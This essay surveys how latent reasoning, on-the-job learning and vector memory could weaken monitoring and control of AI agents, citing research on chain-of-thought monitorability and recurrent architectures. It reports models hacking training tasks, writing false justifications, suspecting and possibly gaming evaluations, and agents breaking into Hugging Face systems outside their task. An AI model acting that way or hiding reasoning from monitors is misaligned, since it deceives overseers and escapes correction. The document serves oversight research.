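# How Latent Reasoning, Continual Learning and Persistent Memory Could Weaken Control of AI Agents

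## Why today's AI agents can be watched and tested

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop so that it can carry out a task over many steps, such as searching files, changing code, running it, reading the error and trying again. The people responsible for an agent test it before release, watch it while it works and investigate when something goes wrong. Three features of today's agents make this work easier. They do most of their difficult reasoning in readable text. Their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to any input, stay the same after release. The information they carry over from one session to the next is mostly stored as text that a person can open or delete.

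The properties that let people watch and test today's AI agents may not survive further development. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, gives this warning and calls the properties contingent. Latent reasoning would put a network's intermediate reasoning into internal vectors instead of written text. Continual learning would let an agent acquire lasting skills or knowledge during deployment, and persistent memory lets it keep information for later sessions. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that some erosion has already begun, citing the institute's own pre-release tests.

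### How a language-model agent works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, then transforms the result by multiplying it by numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Activations are the numbers the layers compute as the model processes a particular text, so unlike the weights, they are specific to a single run. Nearly all leading models use a version of this design, called the Transformer.

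At the top of the stack, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the stack again. The context window is the text the model can draw on at that moment, including the user's request and the model's own output so far. When a session closes, the context is cleared. The next session starts with the same weights and an empty context, unless the software puts saved notes back in.

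Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Reasoning models learn at this stage to write at length before they answer or act. This text is called the chain of thought (CoT). The reward usually depends on the final result, so training shapes the CoT only indirectly.

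A model can only produce text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as an instruction to run a command, and the surrounding software (the harness) carries it out and adds the result to the context. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* compares the model to a brain in a vat, because the harness supplies the tools, runs them, and controls how the model sees the results. An agent fixing a bug might write two paragraphs about where the fault could lie, call a tool to open a file, reason about the contents, and call another tool to edit them. The harness can record all of this in a transcript and can refuse to carry out a call.

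### Control without trust

AI control is the set of safety measures meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI system is not trustworthy. Alignment is the effort to give a model goals and habits that people can trust. Either might prevent serious harm when the other fails, since a well-aligned model could be safe with nobody watching it, and control measures could stop a badly misaligned model's harmful actions before they do much damage.

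Control is worth working on because nobody can yet show that alignment has succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute says that alignment remains unsolved and that developers cannot guarantee their agents will always behave as intended. Experts who spoke to the institute disagreed about whether safeguards during use will be enough to make up for this, or whether developers also need stronger evidence, before release, that the model is aligned.

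Most control measures need a monitor, a person or model that reviews an agent's reasoning, actions or internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Typically, the monitor is an advanced model that reviews another model's tool calls and chain of thought. When something looks wrong, the harness can block the action, undo it, ask the agent for a different output, or pass the case to a human.

Monitorability is how reliably overseers can tell what a system is doing from the evidence it leaves. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats it as a joint property of the agent and the monitor. This seems right, because a more capable monitor extracts more from the same transcript, and some agents leave transcripts that are easier to follow. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's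 safety cases, the structured arguments a developer makes that a system is safe.

### Five properties that overseers use

| Property of today's agents | What it lets an overseer do | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard reasoning passes through text | Read a plan before the agent completes it | Networks that reason at length in vectors |
| Reasoning style comes largely from human writing | Understand the CoT without decoding it | Much heavier training on task results or on model-generated text |
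| Weights stay fixed after release | Apply one finding to every copy, and rerun the same model after an incident | Weight updates during deployment |
| The tested model is the deployed one | Treat pre-release tests as evidence about real use | Copies that each learn or accumulate memory separately |
| Overseers can inspect or reset an agent's state | Read, correct or delete what the agent carries forward | Memory in vectors or in the weights |

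### Why hard reasoning has to pass through text

The standard argument comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by around forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. The argument starts from working memory. A task with many dependent steps requires somewhere to keep intermediate results for later steps to use.

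Inside a Transformer, a layer can pass its results up to the next layer, at the same token or at later ones, but never back down. Once a computation reaches the top layer, it can continue only if the model writes a token, which is then fed back in at the first layer.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer counts as one step. However long the prompt, the model can run a chain of at most 100 dependent steps before it must write a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the chain can grow to around 100,000 steps, but it must pass through a written token at least once every 100 steps. Researchers call the longest unreadable stretch the system's opaque serial depth. For a sufficiently hard task, some of the information the model is using must therefore appear in the CoT.

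People may still be unable to understand the reasoning, because a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues respond that pretraining on human language leaves models with a strong tendency to use words in their reasoning roughly as people do. They call the two claims together the externalized reasoning property. Either claim could fail without the other, because the first depends on architecture and the second on training history.

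They also distinguish necessity, where the model cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning, from propensity, where it could manage without doing so but tends to write anyway. The distinction matters because further training could weaken a tendency, and a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning might override it. Necessity comes from an architectural limit, which remains until the architecture changes or the model learns to do more reasoning between tokens.

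Korbak and colleagues think that many of the gravest risks, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control, are likely to involve hard tasks, since they call for planning and avoiding detection. They rightly leave open whether dangerous tasks are hard in general. An agent with broad permissions on a company's database could do great damage with one short command.

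There is fairly good practical evidence that reading a model's CoT helps to detect misbehaviour. When models have exploited a flaw in their training tasks, their CoT has often shown it, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". OpenAI ran 13 evaluations across 24 test environments and found that in almost every setting a monitor did substantially better with the CoT than with actions and final outputs alone. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. Monitoring performance varied, however, and was very poor on one test of whether reasoning about flattery was visible. OpenAI also cautions that results from these constructed tests may not carry over to misbehaviour in real use.

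The main weakness of CoT monitoring is that the text can leave out what drove the decision. Anthropic researchers tested for this in April 2025 by putting hints into test questions and checking whether a model that used a hint would mention it. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

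Those low figures need careful interpretation. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful on other measures. The experiment is also a poor test of the working-memory argument, because a model can follow a hint to a test answer with very little reasoning, so the results mostly measure propensity. They are good grounds for refusing to treat a clean CoT as proof of innocence, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent could plan a long and complicated sabotage without writing any of it down.

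### What human writing contributes

Korbak (2025), in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, describes it as lucky that models reason in natural language rather than in opaque vectors. Because the chain of thought resembles ordinary prose, a developer can build a working monitor by giving it to an existing language model with a short instruction. Early monitors were often built this way, sometimes with a less capable model than the agent under review.

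Models learn to write like people from their training data, and nothing in a reward for correct results directly maintains that habit. Korbak and colleagues point out that before reasoning models, nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or rated. Large-scale reinforcement learning on results changes that balance. Pachocki names model-generated training data as another influence. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, shares the concern. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes the ability to see a model's reasoning as fragile and something that technical and commercial pressures could take away.

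Even while models still reason in human-sounding prose, that prose can mislead a monitor because it is persuasive. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often left this shortcut out of their CoT and wrote a false justification for the answer, so a monitor reading the CoT would see a plausible argument and no sign of the shortcut.

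One British result suggests that a monitor can perform worse when it also reads an agent's full CoT. In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of the records in which it had committed a violation. When the monitor also received the full CoT, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI's published documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the drop in detection, and the UK AI Security Institute raises the possibility that models from one family share blind spots. The result comes from a single pairing of related models, so it can't overturn OpenAI's broader finding that reading the CoT helps. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* describes research with a similar result, in which monitoring faltered when the written reasoning was the main clue.

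### Fixed weights, matching tests and readable memory

Test results remain valid as long as a model's weights stay fixed. If a tester discovers that a certain kind of request makes a model reveal passwords, the finding applies to every copy in use and will still apply days later. After an incident, investigators can load the same weights, supply the same context and look at what the model does. If an agent's weights changed as it worked, testers could not rely on earlier findings and investigators could not recreate the incident, unless someone had saved each version.

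The same weights can still behave very differently in new settings, because a model's output depends on its context and tools, and users keep finding uses that testers didn't think of. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, cites this as one reason to measure systems after deployment. It says this measurement is needed to confirm that a system works as expected in real conditions, track drift and unforeseen outputs, and look for side effects in new settings.

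A pre-release test is good evidence about a released agent only if the developer releases the same system it tested. Today the developer can do this by releasing the same weights, though changing the agent's tools or standing instructions already makes it somewhat different from the tested system. If each customer's agent learned separately, there would soon be thousands of slightly different systems, and the original test would have covered only the version they all started from.

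The bigger problem at present is that a model may recognise the test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, warns that a model capable of deception could appear benign under evaluation and act differently once deployed. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, reports that such evaluation gaming already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. In a November 2026 OpenAI study, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A written suspicion doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, and the figures omit any suspicions the models didn't write down. Still, testing a model with the same weights as the deployed one is clearly not enough to make the test representative.

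People can inspect an agent's memory when it is stored as text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads standing instructions from a text file that people write, and it can also keep its own notes about preferences and corrections. According to *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, people can edit such files directly and keep old versions of project files. If an agent has picked up a bad instruction, an overseer can search for the line, delete it and start a fresh session. Taylor warns that future systems might store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions, which would leave overseers with no line of text to find and delete.

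Even in readable notes, an agent's guess can gain more authority than it deserves once it is stored alongside approved rules, and somebody still has to read the notes. A reset clears the agent's context but leaves its earlier effects in place, including any code it changed or message it sent. The agent's full state also includes activations, which people cannot simply read. In some products, developers have begun to use simple probes, which are small classifiers that look for a given pattern in the activations, but Taylor judges the more advanced techniques too immature for most safety-critical work.

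### Reading the reasoning after an incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) investigates what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI control. They spent six days in total at OpenAI.

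The investigators relied on two sets of text: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and raw CoT. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could connect events with the agents' reasoning. A log of commands can establish that an agent took part, but the investigators needed the CoT to judge whether it recognised the activity as outside its assigned task.

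The work was still slow and uncertain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, whose errors sometimes went unnoticed for a while. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, later wrote that the team reached a pretty good overall understanding of certain questions, including whether the agents knew their conduct was undesired. He also listed several circumstances that made the job easier but probably won't last. For example, the agents communicated and reasoned in natural language, but he wrote that future agents may reason almost entirely in activations.

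## The case that future agents will be harder to oversee

Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, expects agents to reason mostly in activations. This is part of a broader view that technical progress and competition will gradually remove the properties of agents that overseers now use. His colleague Alex Mallen shares that view, as does Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. When news broke in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does some latent reasoning, Greenblatt warned that this could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Tech Brew reported.

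People inside the leading companies have voiced the same worry. Mark Chen of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind co-authored the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, as did Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. The paper warns that latent reasoning models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts", in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sound alarm*.

Taylor gives the most systematic version of the case, listing more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Each is uncertain, Taylor writes, but together they make it likely that oversight will get worse unless somebody intervenes. If twenty changes each had a 10% chance of happening and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 88%. But they are not independent, since several could follow from one decision to adopt a new architecture, and a single change might do little damage.

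The case depends partly on whether agents work better when they reason in vectors or learn on the job, which experiments can settle. It also depends on whether developers would then give up readable reasoning, and whether they could get it back later. These are predictions about incentives, and there is less evidence for them.

### The information argument

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 survey from the research group Aether, collects six arguments for a move to neuralese and seven against, and its author is undecided. The survey defines a neuralese model as one that can run more than 10,000 dependent operations without passing through readable text. For comparison, Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, has 94 layers of about five dependent operations each, so it performs about 470 before it must write a token.

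The survey's first argument is that reasoning in text loses information. After each token, a model's top layer holds a vector of several thousand numbers, but only the chosen token goes back in at the bottom. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as many. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* adds that reasoning in English is wasteful, because the model must also write "glue tokens" such as "the" and "is", which do little to advance the answer.

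Both numbers are upper limits. A token that the model had a 90% chance of writing carries only about 0.15 bits, and much of the vector may be redundant or in a form that later layers can't use.

The calculation also overstates the loss, because the model keeps much of its internal work. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that later tokens can still read the stored results of earlier ones, but only in layers above the one that produced them. In a model with 100 layers, later tokens can use a result from layer 80 in the 20 layers above it but never in layer 1, so the bottleneck is getting results back to the bottom layers.

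Wang and colleagues opened that route by feeding the top-layer vector back in along with each token. Their billion-parameter models matched or approached standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text, and the change added less than 1% to the computation per token. The models also often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of it had moved into the vectors.

In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let every layer of a model read vectors that the same layer and those above it produced at the previous token. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the gain was equivalent to training on 1.38 times as much text. In a model with 4 billion, average accuracy on seventeen benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 47.0%.

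Xiong and colleagues also tested usefulness separately from capacity, by feeding back the vector from one layer at a time and measuring how well the model predicted text. The vectors were all the same size, but the most useful came from the seventh of eight layers in one model and the eighth of ten in the other. They suggest that the final layer's vector was less useful because training specialises that layer in choosing the next token, which the model is about to receive anyway. The differences were small and based on one run per layer.

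Vectors do carry useful information that tokens leave out, but the benefit in these experiments was modest. Thousands of times the capacity helped about as much as 40% or 50% more training text. A gain of that size would still be attractive to a company that spends billions on training. Neither experiment shows how much a leading model would gain, or whether vectors could replace written reasoning on a task that takes days.

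### Five further arguments for neuralese

Companies are shifting their training spending from pretraining to later stages such as reinforcement learning. This suits recurrent models, which feed their internal vectors back into themselves. In pretraining the text already exists, so a standard Transformer can process all its tokens at once. A recurrent model has to finish computing one token's vector before it can start on the next, which makes training much slower. This handicap shrinks in reinforcement learning, because any model must generate its attempts one token at a time. According to the survey, companies until recently spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on later stages, whereas xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply equal spending on both. The shift in spending is an empirical claim, but it is a prediction that the shift will be enough to make recurrent models worthwhile.

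The survey also cites more than ten papers on recurrent language models in a year as evidence of active research, but reports that the two models it examined most closely had unimpressive benchmark scores and that nobody had scaled them up. The evidence of active research has grown since. Xiong and colleagues list seven other designs from 2026 that pass vectors from one token to the next, including one from ByteDance, and Wang's co-authors include several Microsoft researchers. This activity makes a breakthrough more likely but doesn't show that one is close.

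Another argument is that people can apparently reason without words, which suggests that AI agents may be able to as well. Einstein wrote that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking, and some people report having no inner monologue. A 2015 study of only 11 patients found no correlation between impaired inner speech and executive function. The survey rightly treats this as weak evidence because language models, unlike people, learned most of what they know from text.

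Latent reasoning might also be easier to train than written reasoning. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, might build a good multi-step method directly into the weights more easily than it could teach the model to write tokens that serve as steps. The survey presents this as an intuition and cites no experiment. Written reasoning could have an advantage over many steps, because a discrete symbol is easier to keep exact than a vector that drifts a little each time.

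Finally, a model that can reason in both vectors and text can do anything a text-only model can, and can use vectors whenever they are more efficient. This is close to true by definition, but it does not establish what such a model would cost to train, or whether training would find the better methods that are possible in principle.

### Agents that learn on the job

AI developers have an economic reason to pursue continual learning. A new employee becomes more valuable over months as they learn which customers are difficult and which shortcuts fail. Today's agents do far more work than any one person, but that work doesn't change their weights. An agent that improved as an employee does would be worth more in almost any open-ended office job, and AI developers could use it in their own research.

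Customers would almost certainly pay for agents that learn on the job. It is less clear that this learning would be unreadable, because an agent can keep its lessons in text notes. The argument for weight changes is that models handle large collections of interrelated notes poorly, so some skills may have to be trained into the weights, much as a musician's technique comes more from practice than from written instructions. Whether notes are this limited is an empirical question. If they are, companies will have an incentive to let agents learn through weight changes, because an agent restricted to text notes would be a worse product.

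### Why a little opaque computation could lead to more

Greenblatt worries that if a small amount of latent reasoning improves a model, the developer could then easily increase the amount. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a follow-up by the survey's author, quotes him asking whether OpenAI could run Astra with many more loops after little or no further training, and whether its architecture makes it natural to scale up loops in the next model. The follow-up also explains why loops differ from layers. Extra layers make all of pretraining slower and more expensive, and nobody can add them once training is over, but a developer can train a looped model with few loops and later try running it with more.

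Results so far are mixed on whether running a model for more loops improves its performance. One small looped model trained with an average of 32 loops and could make use of 64 afterwards. Other researchers found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number used in training. Two later models used fewer loops. One used four, and the largest looped model so far, with 20 billion parameters, used only two. These results come from a literature summary that the follow-up's author had an AI model write. If extra loops soon stop improving performance, the ability to add them is much less worrying.

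Cost is the incentive people mention most. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. That range is hard to reconcile with the long-standing finding, described in the literature summary, that extra parameters beat extra loops for the same computing power. Kahn also notes that hidden reasoning is harder for rivals to copy. This seems a weak reason to abandon text, since a company can keep its models' written reasoning private, and the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing it.

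If readable reasoning makes models less efficient, competition gives every developer a reason to abandon it. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* argues that no company wants to be the only one to accept that loss of efficiency. The company that keeps readable reasoning bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit of fewer serious accidents. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, and Kokotajlo warned that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were right, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

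This is a prediction about how companies will behave, and they have some reasons to behave otherwise. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents them, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning until other methods can provide similar insight. But the advice is qualified by "All else equal", so it doesn't cover the worrying case, in which an opaque model is clearly better. According to the Aether survey, companies would then be unlikely to accept worse performance for long to keep reasoning readable.

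### Why it might be hard to go back

If a developer tried opaque reasoning and monitoring suffered, Mallen thinks returning to text would be "a huge cost". He expects that models able to reason privately for any length of time will develop concepts that people don't understand. Groups of agents might then communicate in vectors too, because it is more efficient. By that stage, a company that went back to text would have to retrain its models, rebuild the way its agents work together, and accept slower agents.

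After the first reports about Astra, Greenblatt hoped that it was not already too late to avoid the most worrying architectures. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) argues that a company can abandon a hard-to-monitor architecture more easily early in its research. Once the company has built its products and its next training run around a design, abandoning it could mean giving up a generation of progress. Redwood therefore wants companies to report on internal prototypes as well as released models.

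Losing readable reasoning could also remove the evidence that would persuade a company to restore it. Taylor describes the CoT as some of the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers that they need to act. A manager can see the problem when an agent writes out a plan to break a rule, but may reasonably ask whether an unusual pattern in the agent's activations means anything.

No company is known to have reversed such a change in a leading model, so claims about how hard it would be are predictions. The difficulty would probably depend on how far the change had gone. Running a looped model with fewer loops might be easy, but retraining thousands of agents that share memories as vectors would be hard. The difficulty of switching also applies to moving away from text, and today it favours text because developers have built their models, data and tools around it.

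### How the changes could compound

Latent reasoning, opaque memory and vector messages can each lengthen the stretch of computation that nobody can read, and their effects add up when a single system combines them. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out rules for measuring its length.

| What the agent does | Longest unreadable stretch |
|---|---|
| Reasons, takes notes and sends messages in text | One pass through the layers, however long it works |
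| Runs all its layers four times before each token | Four passes |
| Feeds its vectors back in for 1,000 steps | 1,000 passes |
| Saves vectors and reads them in later sessions | The longest chain running through those memories |
| Exchanges vectors with other agents | The longest chain running through the group |
| Updates its weights between sessions | No increase on this measure |

The 100-layer model from the earlier example takes 100 unreadable steps in a row when it reasons in text. If it loops through its layers four times per token and feeds its vectors back for 1,000 tokens, that number grows to 400,000. If memories stored as vectors link 50 such sessions, it reaches 20 million. Like the 65,536 bits, this is an upper limit, and an agent may have no use for most of those steps.

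Continual learning through weight updates could also reduce how much of its reasoning an agent writes down. In the comments on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a reader argued that continual learning resembles neuralese because it also carries thinking forward in a form people can't read. The survey's author replied that an agent would still have to write out any reasoning too long for a single pass, no matter when it had learned the facts involved. That is right, but learning can also shorten the reasoning that has to be written out. Redwood notes that researchers have trained models to do several written steps in a single pass without making the network deeper. An agent that kept learning might similarly write out a procedure in its first month and perform it without writing out the steps by its sixth. Whether learning during deployment would have this effect is an open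 empirical question.

The changes could also compound by disabling safeguards that normally compensate for one another's failures. Suppose an agent maintains a company's payment software for a year and then removes a check that blocks duplicate payments. Today, investigators could read its reasoning, search its notes for the source of the idea and run the same weights again. With all the changes in place, the decisive reasoning would have taken place in vectors rather than text, and whatever the agent had learned that led to the decision would be somewhere in its weights, which might have changed again since. The pre-release tests would have been run on a version that was a year out of date.

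A company could prevent some of this by periodically saving a copy of the weights or by allowing memory only in text. It would also still have a record of the agent's actions. Taylor calls monitoring actions alone a floor for oversight, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. But deleting an old check might be routine maintenance or sabotage, and the log of commands would look the same in both cases.

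## The case that readable reasoning and fixed weights will last

A company ends up with that uninformative log only if its agents have lost the properties that overseers use today. There are two reasons to think many agents will keep them. First, reasoning in vectors may arrive slowly or stay limited, because written language suits these models and recurrent designs are expensive to train. Second, agents may learn and remember mostly through notes and files, which people can read. Either could be true without the other, since an agent might reason in vectors and still keep excellent notes.

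### Why text is hard to leave

The Aether survey gives seven arguments against a move to neuralese. The first is that models can learn to reason in words from documents that work through problems step by step, such as proofs and repair manuals, but no comparable library of reasoning in vectors exists. The survey calls natural language a strong local optimum, meaning that better methods may exist but small moves away from text make the model worse.

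A developer could pretrain a model on text and then retrain it to reason in vectors, but the survey suggests that retraining might cost more than it saves, even if text is slightly less efficient. An agent also has to produce text in the end, because its users want emails, reports and code. It would have to translate its internal concepts if they were very different from human ones, and it would gain less from reasoning in vectors if they were similar. This argument seems right for short tasks, but an agent that worked for two days and then wrote a one-page summary would only have to translate once.

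The survey uses human thinking as evidence on this side too. Most people can't help thinking in words, and many write things down to solve hard problems. A player in a bluffing game would probably lose much more often if her opponents could read her inner monologue, which suggests that she does much of her planning in words. This evidence is no stronger than the evidence from Einstein on the other side.

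### Why pretraining favours ordinary Transformers

The second argument is that recurrence slows pretraining. Suppose a model with 100 layers is learning from a document of 2,048 tokens. An ordinary Transformer processes all the tokens together, so it needs 100 sequential steps, one for each layer. A model that feeds its top-layer vector into the next token must finish all 100 layers for one token before starting the next, so it needs 204,800. The total arithmetic may hardly change, but far less of it can run in parallel.

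Chips can fill the waiting time by working on other documents, but beyond a certain batch size, adding more documents to each weight update improves the model very little. According to the survey, companies rarely train a model for longer than six months, because they want to use the latest hardware and methods. Six months allows about 1.6 million updates at ten seconds each, but only 400,000 at forty seconds, so a slower model has to learn more from each update. The survey lists this trade-off between depth and training time as a separate argument, and it applies to any design that makes each pass longer.

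A recurrent model might recover some of the time it loses by processing tokens in sequence if it has fewer layers. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a recurrent model with two levels of depth predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with sixteen. But running 2,048 tokens through two levels takes 4,096 sequential steps, 256 times as many as the ordinary model's sixteen. The models were trained on only about a billion tokens, so the result may not hold for a leading model.

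Reinforcement learning can't easily replace pretraining, because it needs a model that already reasons fairly well. If a model succeeds at a problem one time in ten, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of producing at least one success for training to reinforce. If it succeeds one time in 10,000, the chance is 0.16%, and almost all the computation is wasted. Ordinary models avoid this problem because pretraining has already exposed them to millions of worked solutions. A model that had to learn to reason in vectors from scratch would lack that preparation, so the shift in spending towards reinforcement learning helps recurrent models only if they acquire some ability first.

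Training with long recurrence is also unstable, because correcting an early step requires sending a signal back through every later one. If each step shrinks the signal by 10%, about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. If each step enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Researchers have known about this problem for 30 years, and the survey argues that they would probably have found an easy solution by now. A new architecture would also have to compete with one that engineers have spent years optimising. The reports about GPT-6 Astra weaken this argument, since at least one leading company seems to have found some recurrence worthwhile.

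### What loops cost

Running the same layers several times for each token avoids most of the waiting, because all the tokens can go through the first loop together and then through the second. The extra loops still require computation. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured their benefit across 116 training runs and found that running a block of layers *r* times is worth about *r*^0.46 separate blocks. Four loops therefore take as much computation as four blocks but are worth only about 1.9. In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performed as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

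Developers can reduce the compute needed for training by sending corrections back through only the last few loops. The survey mentions this as a possible workaround, but Schwethelm and colleagues found that it lowered the exponent from 0.46 to 0.38, so each loop became less useful. Giving information several parallel routes between loops raised the exponent to 0.65.

Other results favor looped models, at least those with few loops. In *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), models with two loops and up to a billion parameters reached a given score with less training computation than ordinary ones. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) also reports that two loops gave the best trade-off under a fixed training budget. Retraining an existing model to use loops may also take little computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) converted an existing model into a looped one by adding a single learned number and changing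 the training objective. The looped model outperformed the original on most benchmarks when both received the same further training.

Cost therefore seems a weak reason to expect developers to avoid two loops, but a fairly strong reason to expect them to avoid dozens. A model with two loops would still be far short of the survey's threshold of 10,000 operations for neuralese, which Qwen3-235B would need 22 loops to cross. Training budgets give developers little reason to use that many at present. Greenblatt worries that a developer could train with few loops and add more later, and training budgets don't rule that out.

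### Learning through notes

Agents can learn without any change to their weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a review of the field, treats the harness as a second place where new capability can accumulate. HunterJay's essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that learning this way could be enough for most practical purposes. When an agent finishes a task, it writes short memories, such as a customer's preference for German, which go into its context in every later session. It also writes detailed documentation of what it did and learned, which stays on disk until an agent needs it.

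HunterJay uses invented numbers to illustrate how long this arrangement could work. Suppose an agent has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for each task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which could inherit the notes, compress them and continue the work. An agent that added only 1,000 tokens a day would take 500 days to fill the same space. The system in *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) instead retrieves only the notes relevant to each question, so the amount of memory in the context stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

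Notes don't yet work this well. HunterJay thinks this is because an agent has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and then predict how that copy will interpret a short message. HunterJay suggests that developers could train this skill by giving the notes to a new copy, setting it further tasks and rewarding both copies for the results, with a penalty for long notes. HunterJay hasn't tested this and admits that it might encourage very dense notes that people find hard to read. That would be a serious problem for overseers, because the main advantage of notes over weights is that people can read them. Even if the notes were in plain English, overseers would have to read roughly 300,000 words to check 500,000 tokens of memories.

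The best direct test of text-based learning, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), concludes that text alone is insufficient in most of the settings it tried. It compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Methods that rewrote the model's instructions learned quickly and then forgot. One improved accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology. But a written playbook and changes to the weights both helped on tasks where the agent's own actions changed what it faced next.

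These results are only modest evidence against HunterJay's expectation that note-taking will improve as models become more intelligent, because the model tested was small and answered without writing out its reasoning. A method that keeps rewriting one set of instructions can also erase earlier lessons, whereas an agent with a folder of documentation can keep its old files unchanged.

### Byrnes's objection

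Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks proposals like this one are based on confusing information with knowledge. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he argues that notes can record what is going on but can't supply a new way of understanding a subject, so no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of an expert with 20 years in a field. He imagines sealing a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase associated with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks real geniuses would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models with fixed weights would not, however much context they had.

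Byrnes proposes training a model on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer difficult new questions or extend the subject. It would have to make sense of the textbooks within one pass through its layers to write each token. Understanding eigenvectors depends on understanding matrix multiplication, which depends on understanding matrices, and the model would have to rebuild this sequence at every token. Its own notes would be more text that it didn't understand. A human student doesn't have this problem because her brain changes as she studies.

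One commenter replied that good notes could shorten the sequence. After working out what a matrix is, the model could write an explanation suited to its own early layers. On later passes it would grasp the idea almost at once, leaving most of its layers free for the next one. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write such explanations, though the commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that the training could be very inefficient. Byrnes answered that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass, and added that nobody had run the experiment.

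*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) gives a mathematical version of a similar objection. Suppose a field has 100 concepts and an agent must know what happens when any two combine, which makes 4,950 pairs. If the frozen model gets half of the unfamiliar pairs right by studying examples, it needs at least 4,455 stored examples to reach 95% accuracy overall. A model that learns the underlying rule through its weights may need far fewer. But if the frozen model can already work out 95% of unfamiliar pairs from examples, this minimum no longer applies. Under the theorem, the dispute therefore depends on how well a model can generalise from what it reads, which can be measured. Xu and colleagues have not tested their argument on a leading model.

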